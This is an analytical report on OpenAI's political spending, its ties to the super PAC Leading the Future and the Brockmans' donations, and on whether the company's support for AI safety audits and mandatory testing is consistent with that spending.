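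Leading the Future opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", and by October it was spending millions on at least 48 congressional races. It backed Andy Barr, a Republican Senate candidate in Kentucky who wants federal law to block state AI rules. In 2025, the group and its affiliate Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign for such preemption. Its spokesman says it wants a strong and responsible national framework. OpenAI also wants preemption, but only in exchange for comprehensive federal safety rules.

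The group's best-known target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent millions opposing him and later endorsed his law, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. OpenAI names the same law in its agenda as a model for other states. Legislators considering similar bills in other states will probably pay more attention to that spending than to the later endorsement.

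The New York Times reported in September that the Brockmans had backed out of a pledge to give Leading the Future another $25 million. The group kept their first $25 million for the midterms. The reason they backed out is unclear, because Leading the Future declined to comment and Brockman's spokesman would not discuss his donations. The Brockmans may have come to dislike the group's methods or policies, or wanted to end the bad publicity before OpenAI goes public.

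### OpenAI's June 1 statement

On June 1, two days before it published the agenda, OpenAI tried to separate itself from Leading the Future. OpenAI wrote in a statement that it had given nothing to super PACs or candidates, had no employee-funded political committee, and would be open about any change. It said that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI neither directed Leading the Future nor had "visibility into their operations". The statement also criticized groups that use astroturfing (disguising a paid campaign as a grassroots one).

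Lehane had explained this policy in February, when Anthropic donated $20 million to a group that campaigns for more regulation. He said OpenAI wanted to keep control of its political spending, according to Gold's *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*.

Transformer's reporting makes the separation look less complete. Lehane was among the people who advised on creating Leading the Future, a role the June 1 statement does not mention. People in AI policy circles believe he chose Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders, and neither OpenAI nor the group denied this when Transformer asked. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, wrote in a May 3 text message that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that the corporate funders "all have a say".

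Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI, and that its two leaders make all the decisions. OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI, and that Lehane had been consulted at the start but had no current role.

Leamer's messages are serious evidence because he runs the affiliate, Build American AI, and had no obvious reason to exaggerate OpenAI's part. But they do not prove that the company paid. He may have used "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman, whose money went to Leading the Future, which funds Build American AI. Super PACs such as Leading the Future must disclose their donors, so a direct gift from OpenAI would appear in public records. Build American AI is a nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors, so outsiders cannot check denials that OpenAI funded it. The stronger criticism is that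 OpenAI left out Lehane's early role in a statement meant to clear up its relationship with the group.

Leading the Future's positions also moved closer to OpenAI's in the spring. Build American AI endorsed Illinois's SB 315 soon after OpenAI did, although the bill had already passed. This could reflect OpenAI's influence, or the group may simply have stopped fighting laws it could no longer prevent. Andreessen Horowitz was moving in another direction, and a group it supports opposed both SB 315 and the RAISE Act.

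OpenAI wrote that it had made no donations "to political candidates or campaigns". That is true only if "campaigns" means candidates' campaigns, because a California filing that OpenAI (2026) signed in January lists a ballot measure committee "sponsored by OpenAI". The committee, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, later emailed child safety groups without mentioning OpenAI. The company's June 1 criticism of astroturfing applies fairly well to those emails.

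### Whose money is it?

Critics often add up the AI industry's political money, but the totals are hard to interpret. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors before the midterms, and names OpenAI among the donors. OpenAI says it has given nothing to super PACs. The total also combines donors with opposing goals. Anthropic, for example, gave at least $40 million to Public First Action, which opposes federal preemption. That gift contradicts the claim Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action made to Infobae that all the money is on the side of no regulation.

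| Who paid | Amount | What for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $3.75 million, January to September 2026 | Federal lobbying |
| OpenAI | $10 million, reported pledge | California youth safety ballot measure |
| OpenAI | Nothing, by its own account | Super PACs |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | $25 million | Leading the Future |
| Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm | $50 million | Leading the Future |
| Anthropic | At least $40 million | Public First Action |

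The Brockmans' gift was more than six times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in nine months. The gift is legally separate from OpenAI's own spending, but a member of Congress may not see much difference between a company and its president. Brockman also signed the White House accord on OpenAI's behalf and co-wrote the company's November proposal to limit superintelligence. Because he speaks for OpenAI on safety while helping to fund a campaign against strict rules, lawmakers can reasonably wonder which position to believe.

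OpenAI employees had also complained to Lehane's team about Leading the Future and some of the company's own policy actions, one of them told Transformer. A meeting with Lehane in May was tense. The researcher Shantanu Jain was pleased that colleagues could now show the June 1 statement to congressional staff.

### Did OpenAI change its mind?

Lehane says OpenAI took tougher positions because AI became more capable. This is plausible for the bills OpenAI endorsed in September, after the break-in at Hugging Face.

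The break-in does not explain the change in May, because OpenAI dropped the Illinois liability shield and backed mandatory audits about two months before it happened. By then, OpenAI's support for the shield had brought public ridicule, opposition from Anthropic and objections from its own staff. This pressure is a more likely cause than new capabilities. The new position may still be sincere, since companies often adopt better policies because employees and critics insist, but OpenAI might drop it if the pressure eased.

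The less generous reading is that OpenAI supports strict rules mainly when it has little to lose by doing so. Salvaggio argues in Tech Policy Press that the company's April paper proposed audits and incident reporting much like those in SB 1047, the California bill it had opposed in 2024. He acknowledges a more sympathetic explanation, that OpenAI objected to a state making these rules. Its support for three state laws since then weakens that explanation, unless it also changed its mind about states making such rules.

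Some of OpenAI's conduct in Washington also supports the skeptics. OpenAI backed the June executive order and worked on it with the White House, according to the Revolving Door Project. The order lets companies decide whether to submit a model for up to 30 days of security testing. That same week, OpenAI asked Congress to make testing mandatory. A company can sensibly accept a voluntary system while it waits for a law, but that system also gives Congress a reason to delay the law.

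OpenAI's early support for SB 315 is the best evidence that its political activity matches its agenda, because the law will require large developers to pay for annual audits starting in 2028.

OpenAI's future actions could distinguish the two readings better than more statements. The company says it supports audits in a Massachusetts frontier safety bill. If lawmakers try to weaken the audits, it could oppose the change or quietly accept it. In Congress, it could endorse a specific bill with mandatory tests and keep supporting it after lawmakers add a right for victims to sue. It could also publish the text of the amendments its lobbyists request, which would show whether they seek the same things Lehane calls for in his essays.

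Brockman could also make OpenAI's case more believable by funding candidates who support the federal rules the company wants, or by asking Leading the Future to stop attacking legislators who write such rules. If he instead gave the group another $25 million and it spent the money against sponsors of mandatory testing, OpenAI's case would become much harder to believe, even if none of the money came from the company.

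OpenAI's next federal lobbying report is due in January 2027 and will cover the lame-duck session, in which Lehane wanted Congress to pass mandatory safety rules. The report will show how much OpenAI spent, but it won't show which side OpenAI was on unless the company names the bills it worked on.
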